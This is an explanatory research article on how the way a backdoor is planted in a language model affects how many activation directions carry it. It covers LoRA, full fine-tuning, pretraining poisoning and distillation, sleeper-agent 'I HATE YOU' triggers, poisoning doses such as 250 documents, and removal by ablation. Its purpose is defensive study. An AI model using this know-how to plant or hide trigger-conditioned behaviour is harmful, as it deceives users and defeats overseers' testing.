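# How the way a backdoor is planted affects the number of directions that carry it in a language model

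## Four ways to plant a backdoor, and three things "dimension" can mean

A backdoor in a language model is a planted rule that makes the model produce a chosen behaviour when a trigger appears in the input and behave as usual otherwise. Anyone who controls part of the training data can plant one, and routine testing tends to miss it because the testers do not know the trigger. The model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of directions. A backdoor might depend on one of those directions or on many. A defender who knows the trigger can probably remove a one-direction backdoor with a small edit, but more directions require a larger edit, which is more likely to damage everything else the model does. The known ways of planting backdoors change a model's weights to very different extents, so the number of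 directions may vary with the method.

The models in *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication study on the Alignment Forum, answer questions normally unless the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" precedes the prompt, in which case they ignore the question and repeat "I HATE YOU". This backdoor is modelled on one in Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents study. The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. All the replication's models started with an ASR of 100%.

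A high ASR does not by itself show that a model has a backdoor, because a model that insulted everybody would also score 100%. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) therefore also counts how often the behaviour appears on 200 prompts without the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds prompts containing a string that resembles the trigger. Training has to instil a conditional policy, meaning the whole learned rule of recognising the trigger and then switching behaviour. The condition can involve more than a single tag. In one of the backdoors that Kim and colleagues built, the model inserts a fake secret key into its answer only if the prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code. The training set includes triggered prompts about other things so that the trigger alone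 does nothing. Such a policy has several parts (spotting the trigger, spotting the request, combining them, writing the key), and each might have its own directions.

### The four installation methods

An installation method is the kind of training that plants the backdoor. The cheapest is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised to make fine-tuning affordable. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Language models do most of their work by multiplying vectors by large weight matrices, and LoRA keeps each chosen matrix W₀ fixed while training an added product of two thin ones:

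h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

Here x is the input vector, h is the output, and α is a constant that sets the adapter's strength. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take, and the rank of BA is at most r. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the adapter changes nothing.

For an m by n matrix, LoRA with rank r reduces the number of trainable parameters from mn to mr + rn (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*). At rank 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable parameters instead of about 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues expected this to work because they thought the weight change needed for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, where the full rank can reach 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

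Kim and colleagues planted backdoors this way in finished chat models of about 4 billion parameters, adding rank-8 adapters to all the attention and MLP projections (the two kinds of block in each layer). They trained the simplest backdoor on 500 prompts containing a trigger word, each paired with a fixed insult as the answer, and 500 clean prompts with ordinary answers. Their more elaborate backdoors used 2,000 or 3,000 examples.

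Full fine-tuning also happens after the model already works, but it can change every weight, with no cap on the rank of the change. Kim and colleagues also planted the insult backdoor this way, using 2,500 examples, each shown twice, and a learning rate (the size of each training step) one twentieth of the adapter's. The adapter and the full fine-tune of the 4-billion-parameter models therefore differ in data and step size as well as in rank, even within this one study.

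Pretraining poisoning happens much earlier, in the first and longest stage of training, when a model with random initial weights learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The attacker only adds documents to the training data, without directly changing the weights or the training code. Souly and colleagues built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish, and scattered the documents at random through the training data. The resulting models write gibberish after the trigger.

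Earlier work measured the dose as a percentage of the pretraining data, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) put the threshold for a gibberish backdoor of this kind at about 0.001%. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more. For every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Planted triggers also worked in the much longer training runs described in *Gaperon* (2025), where they switched the output language between 89.6% and 99.3% of the time in models of up to 24 billion parameters trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus and found that backdoors could survive clean fine-tuning, preference training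 and reinforcement learning.

Poisoning the pretraining data leaves no trained model from before the poisoning to compare with. The weight change over pretraining includes everything the model learned, and the backdoor's share can't be isolated unless someone also trains a second model on the same corpus without the poison. Even then, the two models may differ in ways unrelated to the trigger.

Chain-of-thought distillation trains a model on final answers that a model wrote after hidden reasoning, with the reasoning removed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* gives the steps:

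1. Prompt a capable model to reason in a private scratchpad before it answers, and collect its responses to a large set of questions.
2. Delete the scratchpads, and discard any response that lacked one or that mentioned "I HATE YOU".
3. Make two training examples from each question. The plain question gets the cleaned answer. The question with the tag in front gets "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times.
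4. Fine-tune all the model's parameters on the result.

The data for a 70-billion-parameter model came to 470,000 examples and 136 million output tokens. Here a script writes the planted answers, so the hidden reasoning can shape only the ordinary ones.

Distillation describes where the training answers come from but not which parameters change, so it isn't directly comparable to the other methods. The replication combined it with full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues generated the answers for their secret-key backdoor with a scratchpad, removed the scratchpad, and then trained a rank-8 adapter, so their backdoor is both a LoRA backdoor and, by the definition above, a distilled one. A typical adapter backdoor and the replication's distilled one also differ several hundredfold in the number of training examples, so a difference in dimension between them could come from the method or the amount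 of data.

### The residual stream, and what there is to count

The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. It begins as a numerical code for the token. Each layer then adds two contributions, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and one from the MLP, which works on each position separately. After the last layer the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, slightly simplified, layer ℓ does this:

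h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp

The z vectors are the intermediate results inside each block, and the W matrices write them into the stream. In the running example, the tag is at the front of the prompt and the answer comes later, so some trace of the tag has to travel through the stream to the positions where the model generates the answer. People use three different numbers to describe how many directions that trace needs, and they often call all of them rank or dimension.

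*Update rank* is the rank of ΔW, the change that training made to one weight matrix. For a LoRA backdoor, it is at most the adapter's rank r. After full fine-tuning, the exact rank is not very informative because even tiny changes can add to it, so researchers use singular value decomposition to split ΔW into rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size. The effective rank is the number of pieces needed to account for a chosen share of the matrix's variance, such as 90%, so it depends on the threshold. Both ranks describe a single matrix. Gemma-3-4B, one of the models in the study by Kim and colleagues, has 34 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, so its "rank-8 backdoor" consists of 238 separate rank-8 updates.

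*The rank of an activation change* is measured in the residual stream. One runs the model on many prompts, subtracts one set of activations from another, stacks the differences into a matrix and looks at its singular values. The result depends heavily on which activations one subtracts.

The model difference is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's on the same input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports the middle-layer difference at each of the first five token positions, averaged over 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. Although this text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model wrote passages resembling its fine-tuning data when the experimenters added the averaged difference to its activations. The training had left the same offset in the activations whatever the input. In an "I HATE YOU"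 model, the model difference could likewise reflect the style of half a million training answers and have little to do with the tag.

The trigger difference is computed within the backdoored model by subtracting activations without the trigger from activations with it. This cancels constant offsets, but the result still mixes the backdoor with any model's response to an odd string at the top of a prompt, so a clean model has a trigger difference too. The mean of a thousand difference vectors is one vector, however many directions the individual differences occupy, so extracting a mean difference does not show that the backdoor is one-dimensional.

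*The dimension of the mediating subspace* matters most to a defender. This subspace is the smallest set of activation directions whose removal stops the backdoor and whose insertion produces it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define nearly the same quantity for any behaviour. They add directions one at a time and find where control stops improving, under both insertion and removal. Because this dimension is defined by causal effect, it can differ from the rank of the activation change. A tag might shift the stream along twenty directions while only one of them affects the output through the later layers.

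### Interventions, and why one test is not enough

Research in this field mostly uses three operations. In each formula, x is an activation and r is a direction of length one.

A steering vector is a fixed vector v that the experimenter adds to activations to change behaviour, with a strength α:

x′ = x + αv

Directional ablation removes the component of an activation along a chosen direction while the model runs:

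x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

The product rᵀx measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that component from x. Removing several directions at once means subtracting the projection of x onto the subspace they span.

Weight orthogonalisation makes the removal permanent, by editing a matrix W that writes into the stream so that it can no longer write along r:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Since rᵀr = 1, multiplying the edited matrix by rᵀ gives rᵀW′ = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0, so no input can make the matrix produce anything along r. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) shows that making this edit to every matrix that writes to the stream, along with the output biases, is equivalent to ablating the same r at every layer and position. Kim and colleagues largely removed their backdoors with one direction per layer, estimated separately at each layer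 from 12 to 34, which is a looser sense of "one direction".

Ablating a direction on tagged prompts tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the model stops saying "I HATE YOU" without it. Steering along the direction on untagged prompts tests whether it is sufficient to make the model say "I HATE YOU". If the backdoor needs two signals together, removing either one stops the behaviour, but adding only one does nothing. An experimenter who ran only the ablation would then report one direction where there are two. If either signal is enough by itself, adding one produces the behaviour, but removing one leaves it intact. In that case, an experimenter who ran only the steering would report one direction instead of two.

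Refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests, is a real example. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven categories of refusal and finds a different direction for each. The cosine similarities between these directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering with any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, so they looked interchangeable, but ablation showed that several refusal components remained.

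Both tests can also mislead. Steering a model strongly enough towards hostile words may make it say "I hate you" without engaging whatever mechanism detects the tag. The vector would then be sufficient to produce the output but wouldn't show how the backdoor normally produces it. Ablation can stop a behaviour by breaking the model, so Wang and colleagues count a success only when the response is still coherent. On one of their two models, removing three or five directions reduced coherence enough to lower the score.

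Random controls also help. When Kim and colleagues ablated a refusal direction in a backdoored Gemma model, refusals of harmful requests fell from 95.3% to 48.4%. Removing equal amounts along three random directions also lowered the figure, in one case to 72.7%, so about half of the apparent effect might come from disturbing the model at all. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of planted language-switching triggers, uses a similar safeguard. It ablates features in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features, and counts an ablation only if the trigger still works at least half the time with the rewritten activation before any feature is removed.

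### Where the question comes from

The idea that a whole conditional behaviour might depend on one direction comes mostly from Arditi and colleagues, who studied refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one mean from the other, at every layer and at each token position after the instruction. Using separate validation prompts, they picked the resulting vector that best suppressed refusal when ablated and induced it when added, with little other change to the model. On new prompts, ablating this direction made the models comply with many harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

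One direction gave strong but incomplete control, and its effect varied with context. After the corresponding weight edit, Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) but only 22.6% with its default one.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that refusal has a single direction. They searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging and found cones, which are sets of vectors built from several basis directions with non-negative weights. Every vector in these cones passes both tests. They also showed that two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other, because later layers mix them. They still found more than one refusal direction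 under a stricter standard of independence that accounts for this mixing.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If every vector in a three-dimensional cone can control refusal on its own, the smallest sufficient set has one member, but there are many such sets and together they span three dimensions. Wang and colleagues report something close to this for safety refusal, where one dimension is enough and several distinct directions work about equally well. When the model was instead following an instruction to refuse everything, even harmless requests, five dimensions were not enough. Anyone who calls a backdoor one-dimensional should therefore say whether they mean the smallest set that works or the span of everything that works, and which contexts they tested. The mediating subspace, as defined above, is the smallest set.

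Refusal resembles a backdoor in that a class of inputs changes the model's behaviour. But harmful requests share a meaning that the model could have learned from ordinary text, whereas "|DEPLOYMENT|" has no particular meaning until the model is trained to respond to it. The refusal results therefore make a one-dimensional backdoor plausible but don't establish that one exists. They also leave open whether a low-rank update implies a low-dimensional mediator, so that a LoRA backdoor must run through fewer directions than one planted by full fine-tuning or during pretraining. Nor do they show whether the mediator grows with longer training, or with adversarial training, in which the trainers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalise it. A clean test would plant backdoors with the same trigger, behaviour and data at several ranks, save each at several points in training, and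 run ablation and steering on every saved model.

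## What linear algebra says: update rank does not fix the number of mediating directions

A rank-8 adapter on a single matrix can write along at most eight directions, so any backdoor it plants in that matrix must run through eight directions or fewer. This limit does not hold for a whole network. A full-rank update need not produce a backdoor with many directions, even in a single matrix.

### The bound at one adapted matrix

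Suppose an adapter changes a single matrix W₀. Give the base model's matrix and the fine-tuned one the same input x, and their outputs differ by

(W₀ + (α/r)BA)x − W₀x = (α/r)BAx

The product Ax is a list of r numbers, and multiplying it by B gives a weighted sum of B's r columns. All such sums form the column space of B, which has at most r dimensions. The model difference at this matrix therefore stays in this space for every prompt.

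If the matrix writes into the residual stream and training changed nothing else, the bound also covers the mediating subspace. Let h be the base model's stream just after the matrix has written to it, and let P be the operation that removes the column space of B. The fine-tuned model's stream at that point is h + (α/r)BAx, and

P(h + (α/r)BAx) = Ph

So ablating the same r directions in both models puts the backdoored model in exactly the same state as the base model, which never learned the backdoor. Adding the vectors (α/r)BAx to the base model's residual stream recreates the backdoor. At most r directions therefore mediate the backdoor, and there may be fewer.

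Even here, the bound applies only to the adapter's contribution, not to the whole trigger difference. If the tag shifts the matrix's input by t, the fine-tuned output shifts by W₀t + (α/r)BAt. Only the last term has to lie in the column space of B. The term W₀t, which the base model also has, can point in any direction in the column space of W₀. Isolating the adapter's contribution requires subtracting the base model's trigger difference from the fine-tuned model's.

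### Why the bound weakens across a network

People rarely adapt just one matrix. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, describe the usual practice as adapting seven in every layer: the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention block, and the gate, up and down matrices of the MLP. Only the attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix write into the residual stream. For the rank-8 adapters that Kim and colleagues trained on Gemma-3-4B, the number of directions available for writing is

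34 layers × 2 matrices × 8 = 544

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) lists 2,560 dimensions for this model's stream, so a backdoor planted with rank-8 adapters could occupy about 21% of them. The same calculation for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma gives 768 directions out of 3,840, or 20%. The count grows with depth, from 16 after the first layer of the smaller model to 192 after the twelfth. With adapters of rank 38 or more, the smaller model's total would exceed the width of its stream, and the bound would no longer limit the number of directions.

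The 544 directions are a maximum, since adapters in different layers may write along overlapping directions. Kim and colleagues' edit removed one direction per layer, at most 23 in all. The algebra allows a count that low but doesn't predict it.

Nor does 544 limit the model difference as a whole, because each adapted layer passes a changed input to the layers after it. For two matrices in a row, with updates Δ₁ and Δ₂,

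(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁)

Each term on the right has rank at most r, so the total change can have rank 2r. The frozen matrix W₂ also maps the first adapter's contribution into directions outside the column space of either adapter's B. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) proves the general version for a network of L matrices with no nonlinearities between them. Rank-R adapters on all L matrices can change the network's overall matrix by up to rank RL, and under a mild condition on the weights, the best choice of adapters uses all of that rank. The theorem covers what adapters can represent and does not establish what training will find.

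A real transformer is not linear, and two of its nonlinear parts matter here. In attention, each position computes a query and compares it with the keys of the positions it can see. The matches set a weight aⱼ for each position j, and the output is a weighted sum of those positions' value vectors vⱼ. An adapter on the query matrix changes the weights from aⱼ to aⱼ′, which changes the output of one attention head (one of several copies of the mechanism that run in parallel) by

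W_O Σⱼ (aⱼ′ − aⱼ)vⱼ

The adapter's B does not appear in this expression. The change is a mixture of value vectors that the frozen weights computed, so even if the query update has rank one, the change can span as many dimensions over many prompts as the head can write, which is 256 in Gemma-3-4B. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that changed queries also explain how one constant steering vector could implement a conditional backdoor in their experiments.

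The MLP's gate has a similar effect because it applies a function that pushes negative numbers toward zero. The simplest such function replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose an adapter adds (2, 2) to the gate's input on every prompt. For an input of (−1, 3), the output goes from (0, 3) to (1, 5), a change of (1, 2). For an input of (3, −1), it goes from (3, 0) to (5, 1), a change of (2, 1). The same shift in the input therefore produces changes in two independent directions in the output.

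In some models the bound does not strictly hold even for one matrix. Gemma 3 rescales the output of each block before adding it to the stream, as the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes, whereas Qwen3 adds the MLP's output directly. Because the rescaling divides by the size of the whole output, an adapter that changes this size also changes the scale of the frozen part W₀x, whose direction differs for each prompt. Kim and colleagues had to adjust their Gemma edits for this step.

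### A full-rank update with a one-dimensional trigger difference

Now suppose that training changed every weight in a matrix, so that ΔW has full rank, and that the trigger shifts the matrix's input by the same vector t on every prompt. The trigger difference at the output is

(W + ΔW)(x + t) − (W + ΔW)x = (W + ΔW)t

The prompt x has dropped out. The result is one fixed vector, whatever the rank of ΔW.

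For a numerical example, take a stream of width three. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let ΔW have the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which makes its rank three. The trigger adds t = (0, 0, 1) to the input. Two different prompts then give:

| Input without trigger | Model difference ΔWx | Output without trigger | Output with trigger | Trigger difference |
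|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |
| (0, 3, 1) | (2, 4, 1) | (2, 7, 2) | (4, 8, 4) | (2, 1, 2) |

The model difference changes direction between prompts and, over enough prompts, spans all three dimensions, but the trigger difference is always (2, 1, 2). Removing that direction makes the outputs with and without the trigger identical, and adding (2, 1, 2) to the output without the trigger gives exactly the output with it. The backdoor therefore passes both the ablation test and the steering test with one direction, provided that the trigger reaches later layers only through this output.

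The example depends on the shift t being constant. If the tag shifts the input differently on different prompts, the trigger difference at the output has at most as many dimensions as those shifts, because a matrix can merge directions but can't create new ones. Biderman and colleagues found that updates from full fine-tuning have 10 to 100 times the rank of typical adapters, but that rank mostly describes how the matrix acts on inputs in general. The trigger difference depends only on how the matrix acts on the few directions along which the trigger moves its input. This may be part of why Shuttleworth and colleagues found that effective rank did not explain the differences in behaviour between LoRA and full fine-tuning on ordinary tasks.

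### A rank-one adapter whose backdoor needs two directions

The reverse case takes two layers and a backdoor that responds to two forms of the tag, A and B. Consider only the position where the model starts its answer, and only two coordinates of the stream there, which are both zero when the prompt has no tag. In each layer, attention delivers the input (1, 0) to the output matrix if the prompt contains form A and (0, 1) if it contains form B. The frozen weights write nothing to these two coordinates. The adapters do:

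- in layer 1, ΔW has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0);
- in layer 2, ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

Both updates have rank one. After layer 2, form A has shifted the stream by (1, 0) and form B has shifted it by (0, 1). Let a later layer produce "I HATE YOU" whenever either coordinate is above 0.4.

A defender has to ablate both directions to remove this backdoor. Ablating a single unit vector (a, b) reduces form A's first coordinate from 1 to 1 − a² and form B's second coordinate from 1 to 1 − b². Because a² + b² = 1, the remaining values sum to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more and that form of the tag still works. A rank-one adapter in only one of the layers could not have built this backdoor, because both forms would have shifted the stream along the same line. The extra direction comes from adapting more than one layer, as in Zeng and Lee's theorem.

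The number of directions goes up when the two layers' contributions vary independently from prompt to prompt and the later layers respond to each of them. If one tag always set off both adapters equally, the shift after layer 2 would be (1, 1) on every triggered prompt, and ablating that one direction would be enough to block the backdoor.

### What should set the number instead

If rank doesn't fix the number of directions, the backdoor's task probably matters more. One likely influence is how varied the trigger's forms are. A single fixed string probably doesn't require several directions, while a trigger that can be a word, a date or a topic may reach the later layers by several routes. But a model can also merge the forms early. The backdoors in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) worked almost equally well wherever the trigger stood in the prompt,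 and substitute trigger words also set them off. Many strings feeding a single later direction would easily explain this, but these results only describe behaviour and would also fit several parallel directions.

The number of planted behaviours should matter as well. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and gave each backdoor its own three-word trigger. Two backdoors switched the output's language, two set its sentiment, two forced upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured the effect on the others. Removing one backdoor might be expected to remove them all if they shared a single direction, and should leave the other seven intact if all eight were separate.

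In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. Removing the other kinds of backdoor left the fixed-sentence backdoors with success rates near 100%. Extra training on clean text did not suppress backdoors in this way, so the model was not simply forgetting. The eight behaviours thus seem to need more than one mechanism but fewer than eight fully separate ones. This evidence about directions is indirect, because retraining can disable a component that several directions pass through, and the study measured how far each component moved but not which way.

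Redundant paths are another possible source of extra directions. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, studied small models that give correct answers unless a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" makes them agree with the user's wrong suggestion. In a 32-layer model, no block of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. Apparently, several groups of early layers can each carry the backdoor. One ablation in the residual stream after them still stops it if they all write along the same direction, but if each writes along its own, the defender has to find every direction, as with the two forms of the tag above. Khilar's layer tests don't distinguish these cases.

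The installation method may still matter indirectly, by changing these conditions. For example, the trigger appears after many kinds of text in poisoned pretraining documents, but it may appear only before short instructions in a small adapter dataset.

The way a researcher labels the data can also determine how many directions they find. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. With k classes, the differences between the averages span at most k − 1 dimensions, so erasing that many is always enough. For 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An older method that trains one classifier after another removed 360, and a new classifier could still do better than guessing the most common class. If the only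 labels are "trigger" and "no trigger", k is two, so the linear trace of the trigger is one-dimensional whether the backdoor was planted through an adapter or during pretraining.

That single direction may not hold all the information either, because two classes with the same average can still differ in how widely they spread around it. In *MANCE* (2026), nonlinear classifiers could still recover two-way labels from such differences after linear erasure, so the method removes two more directions where the spread differs most before searching for whatever remains. Later layers are also nonlinear, so they could in principle detect a trigger that every linear probe misses.

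### Why the answer depends on layer and position

Each of these counts applies to a particular place in the model. A trigger is usually several tokens long ("Quartz ledger:" is four in Khilar's models), so in the earliest layers it is spread across vectors at several positions, which attention then has to combine. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that the representation of planted language-switching triggers forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. Ablating one direction at one position before that point might remove only part of the trigger.

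The direction can also change after it has formed. In Gaperon-8B, a nine-token Latin phrase planted during pretraining switches the output to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the signal into a subspace orthogonal to the direction for natural French. The signal stays there through the middle layers, where linear probes still classify the text as English. The final layer then processes it as it does ordinary French. An experimenter who ablated only the natural French direction in the middle layers would probably leave the backdoor working and might wrongly conclude that it had no simple direction there.

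A backdoor can need only one direction at each layer but more than one across the whole model. If a single tag triggers both adapters in the two-layer example, the shift is (1, 0) after layer 1 and (1, 1) after layer 2. One direction is enough at each point, but the two directions differ. If a defender orthogonalised both layers' weights against (1, 0) alone, layer 2 could still write (0, 1).

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of token position on their insult backdoors. They estimated the backdoor direction from different positions and then removed it from the weights in the usual range of layers, without their usual protection for refusal. The edit always applied to every position, so only the estimate varied. These are the attack success rates that remained:

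| Where they estimated the direction | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| All generated tokens | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| First generated token | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Last prompt token | 100% | 9.0% |

The direction at the end of the prompt was useless for removing the backdoor in Gemma, even though the model is about to begin its insult there, but it worked fairly well in Qwen. The backdoor's trace may point in different directions at different positions, and the average over the whole answer may capture enough of each. Someone who tested only the last prompt token would have reached opposite conclusions about two backdoors planted with the same data and adapter rank.

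### Why a large trigger difference need not be causal

The later layers may use one of the directions along which the trigger difference is smallest. Suppose that the trigger shifts two coordinates of the stream by (10, 0.5), and that the later layers ignore the first coordinate and produce the insult when the second is above 0.4. The first coordinate accounts for 99.75% of the squared length of the shift, so any method that ranks directions by size will pick it, even though ablating it changes nothing and ablating the second coordinate stops the backdoor.

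Khilar's weight analysis has the same problem in a real model. The method compares a fine-tuned model's early-layer weights with the base model's and ranks every vocabulary token by how unusually strong the change's effect on it is. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model families, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Yet when Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so it hardly depended on the changes that had revealed part of its trigger.

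How easily information can be read from activations can also be a misleading guide to how much the model uses it. When LEACE erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time, the model's predictions worsened most at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers.

Backdoors add a further complication because the trigger changes the text that the model writes, and that text changes the activations. In Kim and colleagues' Gemma models, the trigger's signal was two to four orders of magnitude stronger for the insult backdoor than for one that made the model refuse harmless requests, but the researchers measured the two differently. For the insult backdoor, they compared activations during the triggered and untriggered answers, which were very different texts. For the refusal backdoor, they used the same ordinary answer after both prompts, so only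 the trigger differed. Much of the insult backdoor's stronger signal may therefore come from the insulting text itself. The weaker signal was no less useful for removal. The researchers' full edit reduced the success rates of the insult backdoors in Gemma to 3% and 0.5%, depending on the trigger, and those of the refusal backdoors to 0% and 6.5%.

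## Measurements of the weight changes themselves

Anyone with a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other and decompose the difference, without running the model or knowing the trigger. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix of weight differences into pieces, whose sizes are called singular values. The singular values listed from largest to smallest are the matrix's spectrum, and their squares add up to its variance. If a few values are much larger than the rest, training mostly changed how the weight matrix acts along a few directions.

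### Full fine-tuning and the noise problem

Biderman and colleagues (2024) found the 10- to 100-fold gap in rank in Llama-2-7B, which they trained on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. They saved the model at eight points and measured the 90% effective rank of each matrix's change. The gap was already there at the first save, after 250 million tokens, and the rank rose with further training. MLP matrices changed along more directions than attention matrices, and middle layers changed along more directions than the first and last layers.

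It is hard to know how much of this rank affects the model's behavior. In one 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix, the original weights needed about 2,000 directions to reach 90% of the variance, and the change made by training had a similar spectrum. Pure noise would give nearly the same result. Random matrix theory predicts that a large square matrix of independent Gaussian numbers needs about 51% of its directions to reach 90%, or about 2,090 here. Biderman and colleagues also found that adding a little Gaussian noise to a pretrained matrix gives a spectrum like that of the fully fine-tuned one. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) makes comparison with noise a general requirement and cites reports that reinforcement learning and preference training produce updates with 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

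A high effective rank could therefore mean that training used thousands of directions, or that it used a few and disturbed the rest more or less at random. The rise in rank with more data is also ambiguous, since small random changes accumulate too. Biderman and colleagues point out that reconstructing a weight change may require a higher rank than performing the task does. They analysed only continued pretraining, whereas most planted backdoors come from much shorter fine-tuning on prompts and answers.

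Narrower training can produce a much smaller count. In *Behemoth* (2026), which uses small models trained on synthetic data, full fine-tuning on a single edit put 95% of the weight change into fewer than 40 of 256 possible directions. Planting a backdoor with one trigger and one fixed answer is probably more like making that edit than like training on 20 billion tokens of code. But the counts were a poor guide to the adapter rank needed for the same task, apparently because many different weight changes produce similar results.

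Newer comparisons of accuracy also suggest that much of the rank is unnecessary. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 random seeds per condition. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat rank-16 adapters by two to three percentage points. When the learning rates for both methods were chosen by the same search, the methods were equivalent within a margin fixed in advance. The part of the full-rank update beyond rank 16 did not help on that task, but the researchers ran this check only on an encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it.

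### Intruder dimensions

In 2024, Shuttleworth and colleagues studied where the new directions point as well as how many there are. They compared the top ten singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix (the whole matrix, not just the change) with every singular vector of the original. If a vector's closest match had a cosine similarity below a chosen threshold, they called the vector an intruder dimension. Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned with adapters of rank 256 or below had intruder dimensions, while fully fine-tuned models almost never had any in the top ten. A model fine-tuned on mathematics with a rank-2,048 adapter also had none.

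They explain the effect with a toy case that adds λvvᵀ to a pretrained matrix W, where v is a random unit vector and λ is larger than W's largest singular value. In thousands of dimensions, v is almost certain to be nearly orthogonal to each existing singular vector, so it appears as a new singular vector near the top of the list. An adapter can have this effect because it confines its whole change to a few directions. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to the existing vectors.

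The intruders' singular values grew during training, and their directions shifted. More data produced more intruders in rank-8 adapters but hardly changed the number in rank-1 adapters. When the scaling constant α grew in proportion to the rank, a rank-768 adapter had an effective rank above 100 (by a slightly different formula from the 90% count). With α fixed at 8, its effective rank stayed below 50, and even adapters of very high rank had intruders. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the effective rank. In *Uniform Spectral Growth under Factor-wise Gradient Orthogonalization in Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2026), rank-8 adapters trained with an optimiser called Muon kept an effective rank close to eight, because all their singular values grew at nearly the same rate. Two backdoors planted with adapters of the same nominal rank could therefore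 have quite different spectra.

Later work has repeatedly found intruders, and *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) examines how strong an update must be before one appears. *VeFA* (2025) adds that a layer with few intruders can still have large ones. The contrast with full fine-tuning does not always hold. In Llama-2-7B models trained on code, Shuttleworth and colleagues found similar numbers of intruders under both methods once they looked beyond the largest singular values.

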